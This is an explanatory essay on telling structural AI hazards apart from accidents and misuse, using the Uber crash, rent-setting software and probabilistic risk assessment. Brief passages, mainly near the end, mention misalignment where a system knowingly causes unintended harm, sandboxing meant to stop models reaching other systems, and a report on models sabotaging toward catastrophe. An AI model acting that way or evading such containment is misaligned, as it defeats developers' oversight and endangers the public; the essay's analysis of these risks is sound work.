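# Structural hazards and accident risks from AI: how to tell them apart, assess them and regulate them

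## Two ways AI can cause harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm both when a system fails and when every system works. Writers on AI risk usually call the failures accidents and the other kind of harm structural risk. Structural risk comes from the way many separate uses of AI combine, or from the way those uses change people's incentives. The two kinds call for different evidence and remedies, so a regulator, court or company has to know which one it is facing.

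A typical AI accident is a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting someone. The car does something nobody wanted. Investigators can look for the fault in its sensors or software, and the manufacturer can fix it.

The other kind of harm can occur even when nobody cheats and no software breaks. In an invented labour market, 1,000 people compete for 200 interviews, which employers hand out in proportion to the applications they receive. Everyone writes ten applications by hand, so each person can expect 0.2 interviews. One applicant then buys an AI writing tool and sends 100 applications, which raises her expected number of interviews to almost two. The other 999 each lose about 0.002 interviews, too little to notice. They sensibly buy the tool as well, because they also want more interviews. Once everyone sends 100 applications, each person can again expect only 0.2 interviews but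 has paid for the tool, and employers have 100,000 applications to read instead of 10,000.

Economists call the loss that the first applicant imposes on the rest an externality, meaning a loss that an actor's choice causes but others bear. The market then settles into what they call an equilibrium, where no actor gains by changing course alone, even if all would be better off if everyone changed. An applicant who goes back to ten handwritten letters can expect 0.02 interviews, a tenth of what she had, so she keeps the tool.

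Climate change is the usual comparison from outside AI. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post by the governance researcher Sam Clarke with Jess Whittlestone, uses fossil fuels to show that a technology can do damage even when it works as intended and no single actor deliberately misuses it.

### The terms

Accident risk is the chance that an AI system behaves in an unintended way and causes harm, judged by how likely and how severe the failure is. The idea was in use in machine learning by 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" and proposed discussing them as practical engineering problems, without extreme scenarios about superintelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) limits the term to failures that happen despite good intentions and reasonable safety practice. Its example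 is Mariner 1, a Venus probe lost at a cost of 80 million dollars because of a missing hyphen in its guidance code.

Misuse means that someone uses AI to do wrong, in the clearest cases out of malice, such as by forging a video to disrupt an election or automating phishing. The person's intent distinguishes misuse from other harms, and the system itself may work perfectly.

A structural hazard is harm that results from many separate uses of AI, each acceptable by itself, because of how they combine or how they change people's incentives. Much of the literature uses the term "structural risk", often with a wider meaning. "Hazard" comes from safety engineering. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that the word there means a condition that can lead to a loss, before any loss has happened. The word fits because a harmful pattern of use can be examined while it is still building up. In the labour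 market described above, counting applications per vacancy would have made the problem visible early.

### The argument against looking only at the last step

By 2019 it was common to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Policies then target that step too, through ethics guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous products and punishment for culprits. Often the causes go back much further, and a government could have intervened at several earlier points.

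Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War as an example. In 1914 the European powers relied on railways to move their armies, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government that feared attack had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped to turn defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, but the example shows the kind of cause they mean. On this reading, the railways contributed to the war while working as intended, without faulty engines or disloyal staff.

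Zwetsloot and Dafoe suppose that in many situations, different behaviour by one agent would have left the risk of harm much the same. The older view, which thinks in terms of misuse and accidents, supposes that it would have reduced the risk a good deal. People who hold that view therefore ask how to change a malicious person's motives or access, or how to make an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

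Simple arithmetic shows when Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right. If 100 skiers cross a slope, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of starting a slide, the chance of at least one slide is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4 per cent. Keeping one skier at home leaves it at 99.4 per cent. Closing the steepest part of the slope, so that each skier's chance drops to 0.1 per cent, cuts the total to 9.5 per cent. With only two skiers on the original slope, however, keeping one at home cuts the risk from 9.75 per cent to 5. The claim is therefore strong where many actors are ready to do the same thing, and much weaker where a few companies dominate a market. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer it as a starting assumption and do not try to count the situations it fits.

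They then ask how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first attack to strike back. AI that analyses sensor data might let a rival find missiles and submarines that used to be hidden. A state that fears losing them has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it doesn't want war. AI can raise the danger in this way without malfunctioning or being used in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is. They also give civilian examples: markets that move towards monopoly because AI favours large firms, workers who lose out because machines have become cheaper, and privacy that erodes because personal data is easier to collect and sell.

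Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask how existing pressures shape the way people build and use AI. These pressures can contribute to what look like simple accidents. Before the fatal Uber crash of 2018, for example, engineers worried about their car's image had switched off its emergency braking. Competition between states can create similar pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage in speed. Both sides can sincerely hold that view and still end up with the weapons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a similar bad equilibrium in the race to deploy AI, where competitors are under pressure to make unsafe choices that are "in no one's best interest".

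The pressure can also come from inside an organisation. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), AI developers may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety process they have set themselves. This claim rests on a pattern drawn from three earlier technological disasters and applied to AI companies. The pattern is a reason to inspect those companies' habits, but it does not show that any one of them is heading for a disaster.

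### A lens or a category

An accident with a structural cause is still an accident. The terms are easy to confuse because Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed structure as a perspective on risk, and later writers have often treated it as a category of risk. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke argues for keeping it a perspective. Anyone can examine any risk for the incentives behind it, so on that reading it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* nevertheless classes the large majority of existential risk from AI as structural, "like climate change".

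*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks into three groups. Some begin with social structures, as when a race pushes a company to release an untested model. Others begin with the AI system, as when recommendation algorithms shift political opinion. The third group consists of harmful feedback loops between the two. Kilian concedes that the sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since each kind of cause sets off the other.

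The wide sense is useful for finding causes, but less useful to an official handling a particular case, since nearly every case has incentives among its causes. The narrower term, structural hazard, covers the flood of job applications, where no single use was unacceptable, but not the Uber crash, where a car hit someone because its makers had disabled a brake.

### Categories in current use

The division into accident, misuse and structure spread quickly. Legal scholars had adopted it by 2022, when it appeared in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a study of the European Union's main AI law. Two more recent schemes are particularly important, one from a leading developer and one from an international panel of experts.

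*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across most non-physical tasks. The paper splits what were previously called accidents into misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and mistakes, where the system does not know it is causing harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might mistakenly overload a transmission line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and that could not have been prevented just by improving any one person's conduct or any one system's alignment or safeguards. This definition is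 based on the 2019 counterfactual, and Dafoe is one of the paper's co-authors.

Later in the same paper, Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes develop over so long a time that, in principle, people have plenty of chance to counteract them. This definition can conflict with the first. Suppose trading programs from a dozen firms trigger one another's sell orders and wreck a market in ten minutes. The crash is structural under the first definition because no single change would have stopped it, but it happened too fast to meet the second. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and leave gaps. The first, counterfactual definition works better for sorting cases, because speed affects how a regulator can respond but has little to do with whether one firm could have prevented the harm.

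Their paper then sets structural risks aside, on the grounds that each tends to need its own solution and that a developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. They also set mistakes aside, because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, already makes severe harm from them unlikely. Their plan therefore covers only misuse and misalignment. That is a defensible choice for a laboratory, but it leaves structural hazards for others to address.

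The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) was written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks "arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy", and the report examines two of them, labour market disruption and the erosion of human autonomy. (Financial regulators and the EU AI Act each use "systemic risk" differently.)

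| | Someone intends harm | The system does something unintended | Harm without a single culprit or fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Structural perspective |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment; mistakes | Structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Misuse | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |

The last column is only a rough match, because Bengio and colleagues define their category by the scale of deployment, not by whether one actor could have prevented the harm. Their evidence on autonomy includes a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours unaided after some months of working with AI. This could happen at a single hospital, which could act on it without any other hospital changing its practices. The loss of skill would be a structural hazard only if it resulted from the combined choices of many hospitals,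 for instance because any hospital that gave up the time AI saves would fall behind competitors that didn't.

Since the start of 2026, some researchers have applied the same reasoning to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision and increasingly interact with one another. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that a system can behave unsafely even when every component is compliant, once the agents influence each other and respond to incentives. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes the same point about agents that are each well aligned, and concludes that safety analysis has to cover populations of agents. Both papers mainly propose frameworks, and they offer better evidence that such failures can happen than of how often they do. It is also unsettled whether these risks should be a separate category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of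 272 experts, lists them separately, but one participant objected that interacting agents mostly make other risks worse.

Whether a harm is treated as an accident or a structural hazard determines who has to act, when, and on what evidence. In an accident, the duty falls on whoever built or ran the system. It applies once the system fails or is known to be at risk of failing, and the evidence comes from that system's test results, logs and failure rates. With a structural hazard, each user can truthfully show that its own use did almost no damage, so the duty has to fall on a body that can bind all the users, or on each of them for a share. It has to be triggered by the condition of something the users have in common, and the evidence has to cover all the uses together and compare the situation with what came before. Proving that the writing tool in the labour market example had no defects,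 for instance, would still leave employers with 100,000 applications to read. Companies have little reason to gather this wider evidence unprompted. As Bengio and colleagues point out, private actors invest less in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a firm that takes extra time over precautions may fall behind rivals that do not.

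## Deciding which kind of harm a case involves

Four questions, asked in this order, will sort most cases:

1. Would the harm occur if every system worked as specified and nobody broke a rule?
2. Would it go away if one actor behaved differently, or would a rival fill the gap?
3. Does it grow in proportion to the number of uses, or faster?
4. Do the failures share a cause?

If the harm needs a malfunction or a broken rule, it is probably an accident, or misuse if somebody broke the rule in order to do harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* traces accidents to poor design, including cases where designers gave a system the wrong objective, so software that follows a bad specification can still cause an accident. The fair comparison is with what a competent designer would have specified for the job beforehand, because anyone with hindsight can write a specification that rules out whatever went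 wrong.

The question about rivals comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe. The answer depends on which actor the investigator considers, since a software vendor can often do things that none of its customers can. It also depends on whether "the harm" means one injury or the rate of such injuries.

If harm doubles when use doubles, an official can estimate the total harm by testing one use and multiplying. If harm grows faster than use, each use may look safe in a test while the total becomes serious. Failures that share a cause will arrive together, and one repair might stop them all, but a shared cause alone does not show whether they are accidents or structural hazards.

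### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

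Uber had by then removed two layers of braking. Its engineers had programmed the software to wait one second before responding to an emergency, because they feared false alarms, and after that to brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. They had also set Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who looked down towards her phone until about a second before impact. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show.

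Zwetsloot and Dafoe blame the missing brakes on career and market pressure, but the evidence is more mixed. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal emails. It reported that managers feared a new chief executive would cancel a programme that lagged behind its rivals, and that a document from November 2017 allowed one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. The timing supports the competitive explanation, but the engineers said their reason was that a sudden stop or swerve could endanger other road users. For Volvo's own braking system, both companies gave the NTSB technical reasons. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Uber did make Volvo's braking available after the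 crash, so engineers could solve these problems, but it is unknown whether competition had kept them from trying earlier.

On the first of the four questions, the crash looks like an accident. The car's computer reported no fault and withheld braking as its designers intended, but a design that doesn't account for jaywalkers is poor for city streets. The operator also broke Uber's ban on phone use, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

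Uber could have prevented this death by itself, either by keeping Volvo's automatic braking on or by keeping the second operator it had removed from each car a few months earlier. It is harder to say whether a more careful Uber would have made the industry safer. Waymo and GM continued their road tests when Uber grounded its fleet, so Uber's withdrawal did not stop testing elsewhere. But this is not evidence that they took the same risks as Uber.

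Crashes like this should rise roughly in line with miles driven if the risk per mile stays constant. If each new competitor makes the others hurry, the risk per mile also rises and crashes increase faster than miles driven, but neither the NTSB nor Business Insider measured such an effect. Uber's test cars did share a risk, because the braking rules were part of the software's design, and any of the 40 cars the company kept in Tempe could have failed in the same way.

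### Rent-setting software and a shared hospital model

Suppose many landlords in a city use the same program to set rents, as American landlords have done with RealPage's software. The program works, and each landlord earns more by following it. Tenants pay more because it is harder to find a cheaper place.

This harm can grow faster than use. Suppose a city has 10,000 flats, and landlords who follow the program add one dollar to each flat's monthly rent for every percentage point of the city's flats that the program prices. At 10 per cent coverage, 1,000 tenants each pay 10 dollars extra, a total of 10,000 dollars a month. At 20 per cent, 2,000 tenants each pay 20 dollars extra, a total of 40,000 dollars a month, so doubling the program's use quadruples the harm.

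Antitrust law determines whether anyone has broken a rule. If landlords who feed private data into a common program are in effect fixing prices, the harm comes from unlawful conduct and is not a structural hazard, because the individual uses were not acceptable. The harm is a structural hazard if they are acting lawfully. A single landlord who stops using the program loses income and barely changes the city's rents. The vendor could have a much larger effect, for instance by no longer using one landlord's private data to advise another, unless its customers then moved to a competitor that still did.

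In another invented case, 50 hospitals buy the same diagnostic model, and each year it wrongly clears 20 patients at each hospital. These are accidents, because the harm comes from a defect. The yearly total would fall from 1,000 patients to 980 if one hospital stopped using the model, and to zero if the vendor repaired it. The number of errors grows in proportion to the number of patients, but the shared flaw also means that a second opinion from a neighbouring hospital would repeat the mistake instead of catching it.

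*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes the nearest documented parallel, COMPAS, a program that courts across the United States used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In a 2016 analysis of more than 18,000 people, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Hoffmann classes the case as an AI failure, and the same failure could reach every courtroom that relied on the program's scores.

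| | Uber crash | Rent-setting software | One flawed model in 50 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with every system working and every rule kept? | Probably not | Yes, if the pricing is lawful | No |
| Gone if one actor changed? | Yes for this death; unclear for the industry | Not if a landlord changed; perhaps if the vendor did | Yes, if the vendor repaired the model |
| Growth with use | In proportion to miles, at constant risk per mile | Faster | In proportion to patients |
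| Shared cause? | Yes, across Uber's fleet | A shared program, but no failure | Yes |

Most of the conflicts in the table arise because the answers are about different things. One company could have prevented Herzberg's death, but perhaps not the pressure to test quickly. The hospital model's flaw is an accident, but no hospital chose for 50 hospitals to depend on a single product. That dependence would remain after the flaw was fixed, so the next flaw would also reach all 50.

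### The dispute over the words

David Krueger, an AI researcher, wanted people to stop sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, posted in January 2023, he argued that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better. He also argued that "misuse" suggests an intent to do harm, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and most people are willing to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He accepted either word on its own but objected to the pair, because it leaves out reckless deployment by people who mean no harm. He expects such deployment by default with any technology that has large externalities and no regulation.

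Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, replied that calling a product's failure an "accident" puts blame on its maker. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger called this a good point. He worried that without talk of structure, people would conclude that developers just need to take more care, and would overlook the incentives to take less.

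Steven Byrnes, another participant, defended "accident" as a word for any outcome that the people who switched the system on did not want. He pointed out that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. In his experience, newcomers assume that a warning about AI catastrophe is about somebody who wants one, so he needs a term for catastrophes that nobody wants. He agreed, though, that dividing harms into accidents and misuse works poorly. If two countries each use AI to try to win a war and humanity dies in the crossfire, Byrnes would call the result neither an accident nor misuse. Krueger answered that the designers would hardly have intended that outcome either, so the line between intended and unintended is less clear than it seems.

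Much of this disagreement is about connotation, but blame and control are separate matters. Shah and colleagues treat them as one when they summarise structural risks as harms where "no single agent is at fault", although their fuller, counterfactual definition does not mention fault. A company that cuts corners in a race may deserve blame even if a rival would have cut the same ones, whereas a job applicant who buys a writing tool because everyone else has one deserves none. Finding that a rival would have done the same therefore shows where a remedy has to work, but it does not clear anyone of blame. Under its rules, the NTSB identifies causes without assigning fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber crash and the company's poor safety culture as a contributor.

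*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* listed the Uber crash as a risk with structural causes that "could also be well-described" as an accident risk. When a commenter objected, Clarke, its main author, replied that he would now say only that it "can partly be described as an accident". He added that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from a mixture of all three. He found it unclear and rather unnecessary to call harm structural when it comes "mostly" from incentives.

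The same exchange produced a more useful scale for judging people, taken from law. It runs from intent, through side effects the actor knew would follow, to recklessness, negligence and accidents nobody could have been expected to foresee. An investigator could place Uber's decisions on that scale without first deciding whether the crash was structural. However, the scale does not show whether restraining Uber would have made the roads safer.

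### Tools for mixed cases

Some failures in a system are not caused by any single part. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such failures are to be expected in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, with tight coupling, where one event follows another so quickly that people have no time or slack to step in. In these systems, small faults will combine sooner or later. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. His leading case was Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open in 1979 while a control-room light made it look closed, and the operators cut back cooling water that the reactor needed.

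The Uber crash partly fits Perrow's account. The changing labels, the lost tracking history, the one-second delay and the distracted operator might each have been survivable alone, but they came together within six seconds. However, Uber's engineers knew that the car would depend on its operator in an emergency, so the combination was foreseeable. Perrow's approach is most useful when each component passes its own tests and the whole system still fails. The remedies it suggests are simplifying the system, adding slack or, in the worst cases, giving up the technology. Critics reply that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are also complex and tightly coupled, yet disciplined organisations run them with few disasters. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* warns that such discipline can decay.

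When the interacting parts belong to different companies, accountability becomes the harder problem. *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's taxonomy of risks to whole societies, is organized around accountability. It uses the method of fault trees, in which engineers divide the possible causes of a failure until the branches cover every case. Its branches depend on whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. One branch, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm for which no institution is primarily responsible. Their example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell acknowledge that a taxonomy can cover every case and still be useless,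 for example if it is based on whether the day of the month is a prime number. Theirs is good for identifying cases where no one is obviously responsible. It is less suited to the Uber crash, where one company was clearly responsible and wider pressures may have mattered too, because a tree assigns each case to a single branch.

*TASRA* tells a fictional story in which employers use an algorithm to screen out applicants who seem likely to be arrested within a year. Some rejected applicants stay unemployed and steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests make the same people look even riskier. The predictions come true partly because people act on them, so an accuracy test would miss the harm.

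Kilian treats such feedback loops as a separate group because they can turn manageable problems into lasting ones. In his main example, companies cut corners on safety to keep up with competitors, and governments invest in AI for national security, which speeds up the race between the companies. He proposes mapping three drivers (trust, power and incentives) at each level from the individual to the global, to find where the loop could be broken. Uber may have had a small feedback loop of its own. According to Business Insider, the company measured progress by the miles a car drove without human help. This measure can discourage operators from taking the wheel when they should, which adds to the miles and makes the software look readier than it is. Kilian's maps show the direction of each influence but not its strength, so they are more useful for finding where to intervene than for predicting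 how much an intervention would achieve.

A working system can also do harm because it is used in the wrong setting. Hoffmann, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, calls this integration harm. It is one of six mechanisms she derived from incident reports. The others are harm by design, misuse, attacks on AI systems, AI failures and failures of human oversight. After Chicago's police adopted a system that detects gunfire, the system sent officers out about 70 times a day, twice the earlier number of dispatches. Officers then reached emergency callers more slowly and were less likely to make an arrest. At Starbucks, scheduling software that matched shifts to expected customers left staff with unpredictable hours and incomes.

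Chicago could drop its detectors and Starbucks could change its schedules without waiting for anyone else, so these integration harms are not structural hazards. They are easy to mistake for structural hazards because nothing has malfunctioned. The Starbucks case would become structural only if rival chains used similar software and took business from any chain that offered steady hours. Some harms are therefore neither accidents nor structural hazards, and for these Hoffmann recommends that the organisation assess the likely effects before adopting the system.

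Hoffmann's categories can overlap, which suits mixed cases. The Uber crash, for example, would count as both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight. In a random sample of 200 incidents from a public database, she linked 89 to AI failures, and some incidents involved several mechanisms. These figures are a poor guide to how common structural hazards are, because the database relies on news reports, which favour striking events, and she leaves out harms that build up without a distinct incident.

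### What to do with a mixed case

An accident is an event, whereas a structural hazard is a feature of a pattern of uses. A case can involve both, because a single event can be an accident and also belong to a harmful pattern.

For a mixed case, it is practical to keep two records. The first covers the event: what failed, who could have prevented it and what they must now change. The second covers the pattern and needs its own evidence, such as rivals making the same trade-off, harm rising faster than use, or a risk that stayed the same after one company withdrew. A story about competitive pressure is a reason to look for that evidence but cannot replace it. There is no need to work out what percentage of the harm was structural. Shah and colleagues advise drawing on the remedies for every type of risk a case involves, and remedies for a fault and for a bad incentive can usually be used together.

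After the Uber crash, the NTSB recommended changes both at Uber and across the industry. It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system for its tests. It also asked the federal road safety regulator to make every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads submit a safety assessment, and asked Arizona to require companies to apply for a testing permit and have experts review the applications. Those rules would also bind Uber's competitors, so a company that took precautions would be less likely to fall behind them. The NTSB could justify the rules without proving that competition had caused the crash, because it had found Arizona's oversight inadequate.

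The repair should not wait for the wider inquiry. In the hospital example, the vendor should correct the model at once, and the hospitals should recheck the patients it cleared. A health authority can then consider separately how many hospitals should depend on the same product.

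## Estimating the risk of accidents

Engineers estimate the risk of accidents with probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chance of each possible failure with the damage it would do. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, and the nuclear, chemical and aerospace industries have since adopted it. At a nuclear plant, assessors look for sequences of events that could damage the reactor core to find out where a safeguard would help most.

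The Reactor Safety Study, which US nuclear regulators published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, two of the method's main tools, according to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to its causes, while an event tree starts with an initial fault and works forward to its possible consequences.

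### From a named event to a number

The calculation can be illustrated with invented numbers for the power-grid agent that Shah and colleagues use as an example of a mistake. The assessor first defines the harmful event: within one year, the agent overloads a transmission line and causes a blackout that costs 50 million dollars. "The agent behaves badly" would be too vague, because people could disagree about whether it had happened.

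The assessor then traces the causes with a fault tree. The blackout happens only if the agent orders an overload, the operator on duty misses the warning and the automatic cut-out fails. The agent might order an overload because nobody told it that a line needed maintenance, or because a sensor gave a false reading.

The assessor next gives each cause a probability. Suppose a missing maintenance notice leads to a dangerous order in 6 per cent of years and a false reading does so in 4 per cent. Either can cause a dangerous order alone, so the chance of one in a given year is 1 − 0.94 × 0.96, or just under 10 per cent. Suppose also that the operator misses one warning in ten and the cut-out fails one time in ten. An accident requires all three failures, so the assessor multiplies 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 and gets about 0.1 per cent a year. Multiplying that by the severity, 50 million dollars, gives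 an expected loss of about 50,000 dollars a year.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the tolerance level, the highest risk that a regulator or company will accept. Assessors cannot calculate this level, because it depends on what people gain from the system and who would suffer if it failed. If the limit for a blackout of this size is 0.01 per cent a year, the agent's risk is ten times too high. The utility could add software that simulates every order in advance and blocks nine in ten of the dangerous ones, which would bring the risk down to the limit. The assessor would then have to go through the tree again, because the new software can also cause trouble, for instance by blocking an order that the grid urgently needs.

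Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the operator relies on the agent's summary. If the agent has no information about the maintenance, the summary will omit it, and the operator might overlook half of the dangerous orders instead of a tenth. The yearly risk without the new software is then 0.5 per cent, five times the original estimate, although the tree still shows the same three barriers.

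### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose that 100 utilities each run an agent with the original 0.1 per cent risk. Their combined expected loss is 100 × 0.001 × 50 million dollars, or 5 million dollars a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one blackout in a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or 9.5 per cent.

The agents might instead share a flaw in the model they all run on, with a 0.1 per cent chance each year that it causes blackouts everywhere at once. The expected annual loss is still 5 million dollars, but on average 999 years in 1,000 pass without a blackout and the remaining year costs 5 billion dollars.

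| 100 deployments, one year | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5 million dollars | 5 million dollars |
| Chance of at least one accident | 9.5 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Chance of two or more accidents | 0.5 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Usual loss in a year with an accident | 50 million dollars | 5 billion dollars |

This is correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, a model or a data source. An insurer with 150 million dollars in reserve could pay for three blackouts. It would run short in about four years out of a million if failures were independent, but in one year out of a thousand with the shared flaw, and then by 4.85 billion dollars. A regulator who looked only at the expected loss would treat the two situations as equal, so the tolerance level should also limit the loss in the worst plausible year.

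In both situations, each utility assesses its own risk as a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 50 million dollars. Only somebody who knows what the other 99 utilities have bought can tell the two situations apart. The blackouts are still accidents, like the flawed model's errors in the 50 hospitals.

Many real cases probably lie between these extremes. If a tenth of each utility's risk came from the shared flaw and the rest from local faults, the expected annual loss would still be $5 million, but a year with a $5 billion loss would occur about once in 10,000 years. An assessor therefore needs evidence of how often users of similar models fail together, which is a question for the empirical studies of monoculture.

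### Probabilities for AI systems

The numbers in the grid example were invented, but engineers can often measure them for real hardware. They can divide a power network into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each part fails, and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern neural network does not divide into parts in this way. Its behaviour can also change with every new release or round of further training, so last year's failure rate may not apply to this year's system. They compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

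Classical risk assessment also depends on experts being able to list most of the ways a system might fail before it does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls this a poor fit for large language models, which work in open-ended settings and can produce errors that look like correct answers. In the grid example, a well-written but wrong maintenance summary would be harder to catch than a blank screen.

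Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the method and published it with a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, and trace how each could lead to harm. To assess whether a system could access confidential information, for example, they list the routes it could take in theory and then test which ones work. They record their assumptions and assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band. The workbook combines the results into a report card.

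Each band is coarse, covering perhaps a factor of ten, because there is too little history to estimate exact probabilities. A single figure would suggest more precision than the evidence supports, but the uncertainty grows when the bands are multiplied together. If the yearly chance of an accident is between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent and the damage is between 10 million and 100 million dollars, the expected loss is between 1,000 and 100,000 dollars a year. If the tolerance level were 10,000 dollars a year, the assessor could not tell whether the system passed. The bands are more useful for deciding which of two risks to tackle first, provided that the risks differ greatly in size.

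Another way to estimate probabilities is to ask experts. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, seeing one another's reasons between rounds. They put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 per cent over five years if nobody adds new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimate was at least 10 per cent.

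According to the study's notes, these figures summarise expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and experts may have imagined different routes to the same harm. The figures are also hard to add up. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but 10 per cent if all 18 described the same event. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon could belong to two of them, but nobody measured by how much. The survey is a reasonable guide to what worries experts most, but it would be a poor basis for setting an insurance premium or deciding whether one product is safe enough.

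### Safety cases

When probabilities are this uncertain, a developer can instead make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case can include a fault tree without giving a probability for every branch, but it needs to state each claim explicitly enough for critics to challenge it.

AI companies have begun to adopt the idea of safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.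 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to stop them reaching other systems. It requires one review before staff can use a model and another before release.

Anthropic has published similar arguments since 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. It rates most of them in words such as "unlikely" and "low", which are easy to read but hard to combine.

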